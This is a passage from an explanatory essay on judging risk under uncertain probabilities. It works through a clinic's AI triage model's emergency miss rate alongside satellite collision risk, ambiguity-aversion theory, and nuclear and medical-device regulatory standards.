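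Suppose the doctors give a 25% probability to a chance of severe harm of 0.02, 65% to 0.1 and 10% to 0.3. The average is 0.1, and 0.3 is the lowest value they are at least 95% sure the chance does not exceed. When the average number of harms is above 3 a year, the miss rate is nearly always above 0.001 and the chance of severe harm is 0.3. If the two quantities are independent, this has a probability of about 0.5%. So 3 is a 99.5% bound, and the 95% bound is about 1.2.

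The exaggeration grows with the number of factors. If an analyst multiplies the 95% bounds of four independent factors, each equally uncertain on a logarithmic scale, the result is a 99.95% bound. Readers who mistake it for a 95% bound will think the system more dangerous than the evidence suggests. If they know that analysts multiply worst cases together, they may mentally reduce the figure, but they can't know by how much.

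The product can also be less cautious than it looks, because the miss rate and the chance of harm may be high for the same reason. For example, vague messages may cause errors by both the model and the nurse. If the two always rise and fall together, the chance of exceeding 3 goes back up to 5%. If the clinic doesn't know how they are related, it can claim only 90% confidence in a product of two 95% bounds, as with the separate bounds for adults and children.

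A simulation that draws one miss rate and one chance of harm for each simulated year avoids the problem, because the analyst can read the 95% bound directly from the results. The results below are for the doctors' probabilities above and independent quantities.

| What the analyst treats as uncertain | Average harms per year | At least one | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither quantity | 0.33 | 28% | 0.5% |
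| Miss rate only | 0.33 | 25% | 1.6% |
| Both | 0.33 | 23% | 2.3% |

The average is 0.33 in every row, so a manager who sees only that number can't tell the rows apart. But three or more severe harms in a year would probably end the project, and the chance of that is almost five times as high in the last row as in the first.

### When worse data make a collision look less likely

All of these calculations represent uncertainty about the miss rate with a probability distribution. Some statisticians think this can give badly wrong results, and their main example is satellite tracking.

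When two satellites are about to pass close to each other, operators estimate how far apart the satellites will be and how uncertain that estimate is. They use both to calculate a probability of collision. Hejduk, Snow and Newman report in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events* that operators typically move a satellite if this probability is 1 in 10,000 or more.

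Suppose two satellites collide if their centres come within 2 metres of each other, and the best estimate is a direct hit. If the measurement error has a standard deviation of σ metres in each direction, the calculated probability of collision is

$$1-e^{-2^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

When a satellite is predicted to hit another object directly, the calculated probability of a collision is 86% if the position error is 1 metre, 2% if it is 10 metres, and 1 in 20,000 if it is 200 metres. Once the error exceeds about 141 metres, even a predicted direct hit gives a probability below the threshold for moving the satellite, so no measurement could lead the operators to act. Engineers call this probability dilution.

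*Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) showed that dilution is a special case of a more general problem. The theorem states that for any probability you would find convincing, such as 99%, and any frequency, such as 95%, there is some false statement to which the posterior distribution will give at least that probability at least that often. The only important condition is that the distribution has no infinitely high peak.

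To see the idea behind the proof, suppose the clinic's true miss rate is 0.001, and consider the statement that the rate is not between 0.000999 and 0.001001. The statement is false, but the interval is so narrow that it contains very little probability. With a uniform prior, the false statement will have a posterior probability above 99.8% whatever the result of a test of 3,000 emergencies.

Nobody at the clinic would ask about such a strange statement, but the theorem also affects more ordinary ones. *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025), a review of alternative methods, gives an example. Carmichael and Williams (2018), in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, found that the more extreme cases tend to occur when the quantity of interest is a non-linear function of several unknowns. The distance between two satellites is such a function, because it depends on the squares of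 the separations in different directions.

The clinic's basic claim does not have this problem. Suppose the true miss rate is 0.0011, so the statement "the rate is at most 0.001" is false. With a uniform prior, the posterior probability of the statement reaches 95% only if the test has no misses, which happens in less than 4% of tests.

The clinic could still underestimate the likelihood of harm if it relies on several untested safeguards. If a patient is hurt only when ten independent safeguards all fail, an analyst who gives each one's failure probability a uniform distribution will calculate a 1 in 1,024 chance of harm. The figure is low only because the analyst has multiplied ten unknown probabilities together, so the lack of testing makes the system look safer. If the clinic then tested each safeguard ten times and each failed nine times, the calculated chance would rise to about 16%.

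### The replies

Bayesians defend the calculation by averaging over a different set of cases. Balch and colleagues consider two satellites that are on a collision course and ask how often the calculation gives a reassuring answer. A Bayesian asks how often satellites collide among all the encounters that get the same answer. If close encounters are spread as evenly as the prior assumes, one in 20,000 of those with a calculated probability of 1 in 20,000 will end in a collision. This holds even where the best estimate was a direct hit, because a very poor measurement adds little to the prior knowledge that collisions are rare.

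This defence depends on the prior. Liu, Williams and Hannig (2025) explain in *Calibrating Bayesian Inference* that Bayesian conclusions are reliable over many repetitions if the prior matches how the unknown quantities actually arise, and can mislead if it doesn't. Researchers often choose a prior for convenience, so Liu and colleagues recommend adjusting Bayesian intervals until they contain the true value as often as claimed, whatever that value is.

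Morris, Hejduk and Newman take a similar view of the collision probability in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*. The calculation assumes that every separation between the satellites is equally likely beforehand, which they consider reasonable as a statement of ignorance but doubtful as a description of how often each separation occurs. The probability can therefore be a defensible degree of belief and still be a poor guide to the number of collisions over many years. For three satellites, they calculated that the 1 in 10,000 threshold would catch, on average, 71%, 70% and 39% of collisions with tracked objects.

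In *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020) accept the criticism of the Bayesian calculation but think that a confidence distribution solves the problem. It looks like a posterior distribution, but its intervals must contain the true value at their stated rate. In a simulation, they placed two satellites 1.99 units apart, just inside the collision distance of 2. As the measurements got noisier, the Bayesian calculation gave a higher and higher probability that there would be no collision. The confidence distribution gave this outcome more than 95% confidence in only 5% of the simulated cases.

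In one example with a measured distance of 5 and an error of 2.5, the Bayesian probability of a collision is just under 5%, while the confidence distribution gives 22%. By Cunen and colleagues' formula, 13.5 of those 22 percentage points are assigned to a distance of exactly zero, although nobody believes an exact hit is that likely. Balch and colleagues had claimed in a rejoinder that confidence distributions also suffer from false confidence. *Point Mass in the Confidence Distribution* (2023) argues that the spike at zero is an advantage, because the false confidence theorem doesn't apply to a distribution that has one. The confidence distribution is calibrated, but its numbers are hard to use as degrees of belief, for example in calculating an expected cost.

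Satellite operators have a more practical answer. Hejduk and colleagues agree that a low probability from poor data does not show that a satellite is safe. They compare it to knowing only that two cars are somewhere in a large car park, where they are probably not next to each other but nobody has seen them. But they recommend treating such a probability like any other when deciding whether to move a satellite, because manoeuvres carry their own risks and operators already accept the risk from debris too small to track, which accounts for about 95% of potential collisions.

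The alternatives would also require many more manoeuvres. In records of about 11,000 close encounters, one method inspired by the critics would have required six to ten times as many. Morris and colleagues examined another, which would catch 99.99% of direct hits but require about eight times as many.

The clinic should avoid presenting a low estimate that comes from ignorance as evidence of safety. An analyst can check for this by recalculating the estimate with less data. With a uniform prior and no misses, testing on 300 emergencies instead of 3,000 would raise the clinic's mean miss rate to 0.0033, as it should. If a calculated risk falls when data are removed, the low figure probably comes from the assumptions.

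### Confidence levels for sets of probabilities

Zanetti has a different objection to second-order probabilities: if an expert can't give a precise probability for an earthquake, there is no reason to expect that giving one for a model of earthquakes will be any easier. In earthquake studies, experts choose several models, weight each by how likely it is to be correct (0.6 and 0.4, for example), and average the models' estimates with those weights to get the overall hazard. Testing the models properly would take thousands of years of data, but records of large earthquakes cover a few centuries at most, so the weights are mostly judgement.

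Defenders of the weights reply that they only translate the experts' rough opinions into numbers. Zanetti answers that the translation is partly arbitrary and that the hazard estimate depends on it. An expert at the clinic might say that the test was "unlikely" to be flawed, without giving a number. An analyst who translates this as 5% gets a bound of 0.0035 on the expected miss rate, and one who chooses 15% gets about 0.0084.

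Zanetti, building on work by Brian Hill and Richard Bradley, proposes attaching levels of confidence to sets of probabilities. The sets fit inside one another, and an expert has more confidence that the true probability lies in a larger set than in a smaller one. The levels are only ranked, so "high" means more confidence than "medium" but doesn't stand for a percentage. The clinic's statement might look like this.

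| Confidence | Miss rate | Expected severe harms per year, if 0.1 of misses lead to one |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.00067 | 0 to 0.67 |
| Medium | 0 to 0.001 | 0 to 1 |
| High | 0 to 0.006 | 0 to 6 |

The widest range uses the earlier bound for a clinic where 0.5% of emergencies are out of scope and the model misses all of them. The managers can see how much the claim weakens when they ask for more confidence. New evidence can also change the confidence without changing the estimate. If the clinic found that its patients never wrote in untested languages or sent photographs, it could state the range of 0 to 0.001 with high confidence.

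The experts would also have less to do, because they would state their confidence in the final frequency directly instead of weighting every part of every model. They would not have to invent dozens of numbers, but their reasoning would be harder to check. A reviewer can challenge a weight of 0.6 for one model more easily than "medium confidence" in a range that came from thinking about everything at once.

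Ranked levels have other drawbacks. To check from past forecasts whether an expert's "high" was justified, someone must first decide how often a high-confidence range should contain the truth. Choosing that percentage would bring back much of the precision that Zanetti wants to avoid. The levels also don't give a single probability for a whole year. If the clinic knows only that the miss rate is between 0 and 0.001, the chance of 11 or more misses could be anything from 0 to about 42%. To calculate the 5.6% figure, the clinic needs a probability distribution for the miss rate.

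Zanetti thinks the stakes should determine how much confidence a decision requires. The managers might use the medium range to decide whether to extend a trial in which nurses still read every message, but ask for the high range before letting unflagged messages wait in the queue.

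## Deciding whether a risk is acceptable when its likelihood is not fixed

The clinic requires that the model miss at most one emergency in 1,000. The managers could apply this limit directly if they knew the miss rate. Instead they have a mean of 0.00033, a 95% bound of 0.000998 and, once they allow for photographs and untested languages, a range that reaches 0.006. With only these estimates, the rule "accept the model if its miss rate is at most 0.001" may no longer have a clear meaning.

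The sentence is meaningful but incomplete. A class of children can't be taller than 1.4 metres, but the average child, the shortest child or nine children in ten can be, and anyone with a tape measure can check these claims. Similarly, the limit becomes a definite rule once the managers say which feature of their uncertainty they will compare with it.

### Ways to apply one limit

The simplest rule compares the mean of the unknown miss rate, *p*, with the limit, *L*. Zanetti notes that earthquake engineers nearly always summarise a hazard by its mean, although some use the 85th or 90th percentile of their models' estimates.

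Another rule requires a stated probability γ that the system meets the limit:

$$P(p \le L) \ge \gamma$$

With γ = 0.95, this means requiring the 95th percentile of the distribution to be at most *L*. An assessor who distrusts priors can compare the upper confidence bound with *L* instead. At the clinic, the percentile and the bound are almost equal, though they mean different things, as described earlier.

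A worst-case rule replaces the single distribution with a set *C* of distributions and looks at the highest mean that any of them gives:

$$\max_{\pi \in C} E_\pi[p] \le L$$

In the 1950s the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise for people who find this too gloomy. They choose a weight *a* between 0 and 1 and average the worst and best cases:

$$a \max_{\pi \in C} E_\pi[p] + (1-a)\min_{\pi \in C} E_\pi[p] \le L$$

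The last rule keeps one distribution but penalises its spread. It comes from the smooth ambiguity model, which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005) introduced in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*. In one convenient version, the managers accept if

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln E\left[e^{\lambda p}\right] \le L$$

The left side is the known miss rate that the managers would consider as bad as their uncertain one. If λ is close to 0, this rate is close to the mean. A larger λ gives more weight to the possibility that the miss rate is high.

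| What the managers compare with 0.001 | Clinic's figure | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, uniform prior | 0.00033 | Passes |
| 95% upper bound | 0.000998 | Barely passes |
| 99% upper bound | 0.0015 | Fails |
| Probability of meeting the limit, if they require 95% | 95.03% | Barely passes |
| Worst case, if the rate may be anything from 0 to 0.006 | 0.006 | Fails |
| Equal weights on the best and worst of that range | 0.003 | Fails |
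| Mean with a penalty for spread, λ = 2,000 | 0.00055 | Passes |

All these verdicts are about the same model and, apart from the allowance for out-of-scope messages, are based on the same test. Two managers who agree on every fact can therefore reach opposite decisions.

The rules have no fixed order of strictness. Suppose the managers are 95% sure that the miss rate is 0.001 and assign the other 5% to a rate of 0.05, in case the safety argument is flawed. The 95th percentile is then 0.001, which passes, but the mean is 0.0035, which fails. A percentile depends only on how probable the bad cases are, while the mean also depends on how bad they are.

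### The argument for using only the mean

A limit has to come from somewhere. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2015), in *Risk Analysis and Decision Theory*, use an example about licensing a nuclear plant. A plant that runs safely brings society a benefit *a*, a failure costs *c*, and refusing the licence brings some other benefit *b*. If the probability of failure is *P*, the plant is worth *a* − *cP* on average, so a regulator who goes by average value should license it when

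$$P \le \frac{a-b}{c}$$

The limit is the extra benefit divided by the harm that failure would cause. Suppose that without the model, nurses would read every message as soon as it arrived, and that the time the model saves would let them prevent one severe harm a year elsewhere. A model that missed every emergency would cause 10,000 × 0.1, or 1,000 severe harms. The limit is then 1/1,000, the figure the clinic uses.

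Now suppose the regulator doesn't know *P* but gives probability μ(*m*) to each of several possible values *P*(*m*). The average value of the licence is

$$\sum_m \mu(m)\,[a - c\,P(m)] = a - c\sum_m \mu(m)\,P(m)$$

The sum on the right is the mean probability of failure, and nothing else about the distribution affects the result. The same was true earlier of the chance that the model misses a single emergency.

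This calculation assumes that people should maximise an average. The statistician Leonard Savage gave the best-known defence of that assumption in 1954. He proved that anyone who obeys certain axioms of rational choice chooses as if they had a single probability for each event and maximised their average utility, where utility measures how much they value an outcome. His most important axiom, the sure-thing principle, requires people to ignore any case in which two options have the same result. If two models treat children's messages identically, for example, the clinic should choose between them by how they treat adults' messages. These axioms rule out an extra penalty for ignorance.

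### Two urns

Ellsberg (1961) challenged this defence in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. In one of his examples, urn A holds 50 black and 50 red balls, and urn B holds 100 balls that are black or red in unknown proportions. You win $100 if you correctly name the colour of a ball drawn from the urn you choose. Many people don't care which colour they bet on, but prefer to bet on urn A.

No probabilities fit these preferences. Someone who would rather bet on black from A than on black from B must think black has a probability below 0.5 in B. By the same reasoning, they must think red also has a probability below 0.5 in B, but the two probabilities have to add up to 1.

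Ellsberg did not regard this as a mistake. He wrote that many people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than in their best estimates, without expecting the worst. He tried his examples on leading economists and statisticians, and some of them, including Savage, kept to their choices even after they understood the conflict with the axioms.

Economists call a preference for known odds ambiguity aversion. A clinic shows it if it prefers an old model with a known miss rate of 0.001 to a new one whose expected miss rate is also 0.001 but whose true rate could be anywhere from 0 to 0.006.

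*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) explains the choices by supposing that people know too little about urn B to form a single prior. They instead consider a set of priors and judge each bet by its lowest expected utility across the set. If urn B might hold no black balls or no red ones, the worst-case chance of winning a bet on either colour is 0 for urn B and 0.5 for urn A.

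This is the worst-case rule in the table, which Gilboa and Schmeidler derived from its own set of axioms. In the usual theory, if you prefer one option to another, you must still prefer it after both are mixed with the same third option in the same proportions. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third option has the same value whatever happens. They also assume that a person who is indifferent between two options likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one. This makes sense for urn B. Tossing a fair coin to decide which colour to name mixes the two bets, and your chance of winning is then exactly 50% whatever the urn contains.

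Their result also supports the statistician Abraham Wald's older rule of minimising the largest expected loss when no prior is available. The bounds from conservative Bayesian inference, such as the managers' figure of 0.0035, are likewise based on the worst case.

### Refusing free information

Al-Najjar and Weinstein, in *The ambiguity aversion literature*, object that ambiguity-averse people may let irrelevant past costs affect their choices, or avoid information, which most economists would call irrational.

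Another urn shows how someone could come to avoid information. It holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. You must bet either on "black or yellow" or on "red or yellow". The chance of winning with "black or yellow" is exactly 2/3. With "red or yellow" it could be as low as 1/3, so someone following the worst-case rule would bet on "black or yellow".

Before you bet, a friend offers to tell you whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, you are choosing between red and black, and since the urn may contain no black balls, the worst-case rule now favours red. Accepting the offer therefore leads you to bet on "red or yellow" whatever your friend says, even though you judged that bet to be worse before the offer. If you can foresee this, you will decline the offer.

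Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that such behaviour reflects trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity. In this example, a person who would reverse their plan on hearing the answer has a reason not to hear it, unless they can commit to "black or yellow" in advance. A gambler may find it hard to commit, but a clinic can write its rule down before it runs a test, so the objection is much weaker in practice.

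### When the mean leaves something out

The argument for the mean also assumes that ten severe harms are ten times as bad as one. Misses cluster when the rate is uncertain. In the earlier clinic example, this raised the chance of three or more severe harms in a year from 0.5% to 2.3% without changing the average of 0.33. Suppose three or more severe harms in a year would close the clinic, and closing it would do as much damage as 20 more severe harms. The expected damage, measured in severe harms, is then 0.33 + 0.005 × 20 = 0.43 if the rates are known and 0.33 + 0.023 × 20 = 0.79 if they are uncertain.

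This is consistent with Savage's axioms. An expected-utility calculation for the whole year uses the full distribution of *p*, because the loss is no longer proportional to the number of misses. So expected utility theory supports comparing the mean miss rate with a limit only when the loss is proportional to the number of misses. Proportionality is a reasonable approximation for one patient, but less so for a clinic that could close or a company whose 100 clinics all use the same model.

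The choice of prior is a bigger problem, because another prior can halve the clinic's mean or, if it allows for a flawed argument, raise it about tenfold. Savage's theorem shows that a consistent person acts as if they had some prior, but not which prior the clinic should have. A patient harmed by a missed message could reasonably ask why the managers chose one that made the model look safe.

This shows that a clinic needs more than a calculated mean to justify its decision, and that managers who also look at a bound or a range aren't simply making a mistake. It doesn't prove that ambiguity aversion is rational.

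### From a risk report to a decision rule

The form in which analysts report a likelihood limits the managers' options. Kaplan and Garrick distinguished three forms, and Borgonovo and colleagues matched each to a theory of choice. A known frequency fits von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of gambles with known odds. A single degree of belief fits Savage's theory. A "probability of frequency", the full curve of possible rates, fits a later extension of Savage's theory that keeps chance and ignorance separate.

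Only this last form contains enough information to apply all the single-distribution rules in the table, because the managers need the whole curve to find a percentile or penalise the spread.

Borgonovo and colleagues then compare the rules for a system that either fails or doesn't. They associate the mean with Bayesian risk assessment and the worst case with the precautionary principle. The smooth rule always gives a figure between the two, which moves from the mean towards the worst case as λ grows. If the limit lies between them, the system is acceptable below some value of λ and unacceptable above it. For the clinic's posterior distribution, the penalised rate is 0.00041 at λ = 1,000 and 0.00055 at λ = 2,000, and it reaches the limit at a λ slightly above 2,800.

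Few managers could say what their λ is, but an analyst could estimate it by asking which known miss rate they would find just as bad as the uncertain one. An answer of 0.00055 means λ is about 2,000.

Klibanoff and colleagues see it as a strength that their model separates what people believe from how much they dislike ambiguity. This can help a divided committee. More testing may resolve a disagreement between two managers about the distribution. But if they accept the same distribution and have different values of λ, no test result will settle the argument, and they need to discuss how much caution the clinic owes its patients.

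Borgonovo and colleagues trace the idea of paying to reduce ignorance to Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck, who argued in 1992 that it can be rational to pay a premium to replace epistemic uncertainty with aleatory uncertainty, for example about severe damage to a reactor's core. Borgonovo and colleagues add that a decision maker can apply several limits at once and choose the best option that meets them all. The clinic might require a mean of at most 0.0005 and a 99% bound of at most 0.002, and its model would meet both limits.

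### What caution costs

Stricter rules reject more bad models, but also more good ones. The table shows each rule's chance of accepting a model at different true miss rates. With a uniform prior and 3,000 test emergencies, the mean meets the limit if the model misses no more than two, and the 95% bound meets it only if the model misses none. The 99% bound meets it if the model misses none in 4,603.

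| True miss rate | Mean | 95% bound | 99% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 99.6% | 74% | 63% |
| 0.0005 | 81% | 22% | 10% |
| 0.001 | 42% | 5% | 1% |
| 0.002 | 6% | 0.2% | 0.01% |

A clinic that insists on the 99% bound with this test will reject nine out of ten models that are twice as good as it requires. Whether that is too many depends on what the clinic would do without the model.

Kaplan and Garrick observe that we can't avoid risk, only choose between risks. Suppose the clinic's alternative to the model is the ordinary queue, with no one reading messages as they arrive. In the Bayesian network described earlier, nurses overlook about 5% of emergencies and a fifth of those patients suffer severe harm, which comes to about 100 severe harms a year. Even at a miss rate of 0.006, the model would lead to about six. Managers who reject it because 0.006 is above 0.001 would leave patients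 exposed to the greater risk.

The managers' mistake is to consider the worst case only for the model. If they also considered it for the queue, the model would be clearly better. The difference would be smaller if the alternative were nurses who read every message immediately, and a limit of 0.001 would then make more sense.

A worst-case rule can also reject every model. Suppose the set *C* contains every possible prior. One of them puts all its probability on a miss rate of 0.9, and no evidence can change it. The highest mean stays at or above 0.9 after any number of successful tests, so the clinic can never accept a model. To get a useful answer, someone has to leave the most extreme priors out of the set, and that takes as much judgement as choosing a single prior.

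The clinic's figure of 0.006 has a milder form of this problem. Out-of-scope emergencies account for 0.005 of it, so even a model that never missed an ordinary emergency would fail the rule, which therefore can't show which model is better.

Ellsberg himself suggested a less extreme rule than using the worst case alone, which was to average the best estimate and the worst case, weighted by how much confidence a person has in the estimate. With a best estimate of 0.00033 and a worst case of 0.006, the clinic would accept the model only if it gave the best estimate a weight of at least 88%.

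### Machines that allow for ignorance

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) builds this kind of caution into the software itself by combining sets of distributions with conditional value-at-risk, which is the average loss in a chosen share of the worst cases. For the clinic's posterior distribution, the average of the worst 5% of miss rates is 0.0013. This exceeds the limit even though the 95th percentile does not, because the average depends on how high the rates beyond that percentile are.

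Their rule has two settings. One determines what share of the worst outcomes counts, and the other how well a distribution must fit the data to stay in the set. If all outcomes count and the set contains only the best-fitting distribution, the rule minimises expected loss. If all outcomes count but the set is larger, it becomes Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. If only the worst plausible outcome counts, it approaches Wald's minimax rule.

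In one experiment, simulated cars had to reach a target on a grid. A short route crossed three hazardous squares and led to a crash in about 27% of drives, but it had a higher average reward than a safe detour. The cars planned their routes from recorded data that contained only a few observations of each hazardous square.

Löhr and colleagues compared three ways of planning a car's route. A car that maximised its estimated average reward always took the short route. A car that planned to avoid the worst outcomes, but relied on the observed crash rate, also took the short route as long as the data contained no crash, because it estimated the chance of a crash at 0. The car that used a set of plausible crash rates always took the detour and never crashed.

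The second car's method made the mistake of treating 0 misses in 3,000 as a miss rate of 0. The third car's method is close to the clinic's. After *k* observations without a crash, its set contains every crash rate up to 1 − α^(1/*k*). This is the formula for the upper bound after a clean test, although α here measures how well a rate fits the data, not a confidence level. With α = 0.05 and ten observations, the set would include crash rates up to 26%.

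The cautious car earned a lower average reward per drive, and a small grid with three dangerous squares is much simpler than a real road. On artificially degraded medical images, the method matched or beat the other methods in the worst cases. Its average loss was slightly higher on the clearer images and lower on the most degraded ones. Löhr and colleagues leave open whether their sets can offer formal guarantees, which a clinic would want before relying on them for a limit of 0.001.

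### Waiting for more evidence

*Objective and Subjective Rationality* defines a choice as objectively rational if it is at least as good as the alternative under every prior in the set, and subjectively rational if its worst case is at least as good as the alternative's. If accepting a risk is better under some priors and rejecting it is better under others, neither choice is objectively rational. Instead of accepting or rejecting the risk, the managers can then look for evidence that would make the same choice better under every prior.

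The clinic's 99% upper bound on the model's miss rate is 0.0015. Another 1,603 emergencies without a miss would lower it to 0.001. With a uniform prior, the chance that the model misses none of them is 65%. If its true miss rate is 0.0005, the chance is 45%. To collect these emergencies, doctors would have to read about 32,000 more messages, and nurses would have to keep reading every message for another two months.

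More evidence is worth the delay only if it might change the decision. Suppose the managers decide by the mean miss rate, and the time the model saves would prevent one severe harm a year, as in the example that gave the limit. At a mean miss rate of 0.00033, the model causes 0.33 severe harms a year and prevents one, a net reduction of 0.67. Testing it on 1,603 more emergencies would change the managers' decision only if it missed at least four, which has about a 1.5% chance of happening. On average over all possible results, the test would prevent about 0.003 severe harms a year. The two-month delay would lead to about 0.11 additional severe harms, so the test would take about 36 years to make up for it.

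The company with 100 clinics should reach the opposite conclusion. Its clinics receive 1,603 emergencies in about 14 hours, so the delay causes the same 0.11 severe harms in total. But the result applies to 100 times as many patients, so within a little over four months the test prevents as much harm as the delay caused. A test that needs a given number of cases is therefore more worthwhile when the decision will affect more people.

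The kind of evidence matters even more than the amount. Suppose the managers think there is a 5% chance that the safety argument is flawed and the miss rate is really 0.05. If so, the model would cause 50 severe harms a year and prevent one. The expected net number of severe harms prevented by using the model is 0.95 × 0.67 − 0.05 × 49, or −1.8 a year, so they should reject it. If an audit could establish for certain whether the argument was flawed, they could use the model only if it was sound, which has a 95% chance, and prevent a net 0.63 severe harms a year on average. No real audit is that reliable, but a fairly poor one could still be worth far more than the longer test.

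The same holds for the bound of 0.006. Another 1,603 ordinary emergencies without a miss would lower it only to 0.0056. If the clinic instead tested the model on 41 out-of-scope emergencies, sampled as they arrived, and it missed none, the bound would fall to 0.0013. Doing both would bring the bound just within the limit, with at least 90% confidence. However, at 50 out-of-scope emergencies a year, collecting 41 would take about ten months.

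Waiting makes sense only if the missing knowledge can be obtained. In *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, Denti and Pomatto (2022) derive the smooth ambiguity model from axioms and study the special case where a decision maker believes that data could reveal the true probabilities. Data could reveal the miss rate on correctly labelled emergencies, but not the rate on emergencies that the doctors themselves overlook.

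### Fixing the rule before the test

If managers choose a rule after seeing the results, they can nearly always find one that gives the answer they want. Suppose they announce that the 95% bound must be at most 0.001, and the model then misses one of the 3,000 emergencies. The bound is 0.0016, so the model fails. A manager who wants to go ahead can still point out that the mean is only 0.0007, and that serious theorists think only the mean should count.

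A clinic can justify using either the mean or the bound, but not switching between them. If it falls back on the mean whenever a model fails the bound, it is in effect using the mean from the start. A model with a miss rate of 0.001 then has a 42% chance of being accepted, instead of the 5% the clinic announced.

A longer test is open to the same abuse. If the managers extend it by 1,603 emergencies and the model misses one, the 99% bound is 0.0014. They might then recall that the model had passed at 95% on the first 3,000 and accept it anyway. In that case the extension could never have led them to reject the model, and the doctors' extra work was unnecessary. As with any two-stage test, the managers should have planned the extension and its consequences in advance.

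Besides the confidence level, the managers need to fix any prior, value of λ or set of distributions they use, and how they will treat messages on which two doctors disagree, because each of these choices can decide the result. They should also say which results will lead them to reject the model and which will lead them to keep testing. For example, a model at the limit would miss nine or more of 3,000 emergencies less than 1% of the time, so the clinic could reject the model at nine or more misses and, at eight or fewer, continue testing under a plan it has already written down.

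A fixed rule can still require more confidence when more is at stake. Zanetti quotes Brian Hill's suggestion that people might rely on 90% intervals for small stakes and insist on 99% for large ones. The clinic's 90% bound is 0.00077, so by that standard its model already qualifies for a supervised trial, but it would have to handle the other 1,603 emergencies correctly before full use.

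## What standards and regulators accept when probability cannot be estimated

The clinic's managers chose their own rule, but a company that runs a reactor or sells a medical device usually has to follow one that someone else wrote. These rules differ in how much they rely on a probability. US nuclear regulators compare the mean of an uncertain estimate with a numerical guideline. Medical device standards let a manufacturer judge a risk by its severity alone if nobody can estimate the probability. Under British safety regulation, it also matters whether the company could reasonably have done more. Developers of the most capable AI models mostly measure what a model can do rather than how likely it is to cause harm.

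| Practice | What the assessor must show | Result for the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the mean | A mean below the guideline, with other uncertainties examined separately | 0.00033 passes |
| Judge by severity | How bad the harm could be, and careful development | Strict treatment whatever the test found |
| Number plus effort | A bound below the target, and no reasonable safety measure left out | 0.000998 passes, but the clinic must still add cheap safeguards |
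| Capability threshold | What the model can do in tests | No estimate of missed emergencies |

### Nuclear power and the mean

Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which combines the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts to estimate how often an accident such as damage to the reactor core would occur. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), the third revision of Regulatory Guide 1.174, explains how to use these assessments when a plant's owner wants to change something its licence covers. *Sampling Size Issue in PRA Uncertainty Analysis* (Deng, 2018) quotes the previous revision, under which the appropriate figures for a first comparison with the acceptance guidelines "are mean values".

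The earlier argument for the mean explains why a regulator might choose it. But the mean is easy to get wrong. Deng gives the example of a safety function that fails only if two identical pumps both fail during a 24-hour run. The mean failure probability of one pump is 0.000139. Squaring it gives 1.94 in 100 million for the pair, but the correct mean is 5.81 in 100 million, three times as high. Both pumps have the same unknown failure rate, so if one is worse than expected, the other is too. In symbols, for an uncertain probability *X*,

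$$E[X^2] = (E[X])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(X)$$

and an analyst who squares the mean leaves out the variance.

The clinic would make the same mistake if it squared 1/3,002 to get the chance that the model misses two emergencies in a row. With a uniform prior, the correct figure is about twice as high, at 2.2 in 10 million. In Deng's figures, the mean probability that both pumps fail from a common cause is about 9 in a million, 160 times the corrected figure for separate failures.

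Analysts usually estimate the mean by simulation, and too few runs can also distort the estimate. For one widely spread distribution, Deng calculates that it takes about 170,000 runs to get a 90% interval whose width is 2% of the mean. Estimating the 95th percentile with the same relative precision takes about 237,000 runs.

A mean calculated in this way covers only the uncertainty the analyst put into the simulation. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, written for the NRC by Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017), divides epistemic uncertainty into three types. Parameter uncertainty concerns the value of a number, such as the clinic's miss rate. Model uncertainty concerns the assumptions behind the calculation, such as whether the test emergencies were independent. Completeness uncertainty concerns whatever the analysis leaves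 out, such as photographs of handwritten notes if nobody had thought of them.

This division affects whether the clinic meets the limit. If only the miss rate is treated as uncertain, the mean is 0.00033, which meets it. If the managers also include their 5% chance that the argument is flawed, the mean could be as high as 0.0035, which fails. An analyst who reports the lower figure therefore has to explain the possible flaw separately, or the managers will assume the comparison already accounts for it.

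Drouin and colleagues include a programme of monitoring, feedback and corrective action among the remedies for completeness uncertainty. Suppose the clinic's nurses promptly reread a random tenth of the messages that the model leaves in the ordinary queue, and recognise every emergency among them. If the true miss rate were 0.05, the model would miss about ten emergencies a week, and the nurses would have a 98% chance of finding at least one within four weeks. In those four weeks, the model would have missed about 38 emergencies, enough for about four severe harms. If the miss rate were 0.006, the nurses would need about nine weeks on average to find the first miss. Monitoring limits the harm from a mistaken estimate, but some patients are harmed before anyone notices the mistake.

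### Medical devices and severity

In guidance from 2020, ISO explains why some probabilities are hard to estimate. Random faults have physical or chemical causes, such as corrosion or wear, and engineers can estimate the probability of many of them. Systematic faults come from mistakes in design, manufacture or maintenance. Such a fault causes a failure whenever a particular combination of inputs or conditions occurs, and otherwise stays hidden. One of ISO's examples is a hepatitis test whose antibody doesn't detect some variants of the virus. A model that misses every stroke whose only reported symptom is a numb hand has the same kind of fault.

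Measuring how often systematic faults cause failures takes a lot of data, and experts don't agree on how to estimate it. ISO therefore advises manufacturers to concentrate on preventing these faults. When a manufacturer can't estimate the probability of harm, it may base its acceptance criteria on severity alone, but it should still set those criteria before assessing the risk.

BSI, the British standards body, describes similar advice in a 2009 report on medical device software. Software doesn't wear out, and the probability of an anomaly is very hard to estimate, so analysts should look for ways the software could contribute to harm. They will usually have to judge the resulting risks by severity alone.

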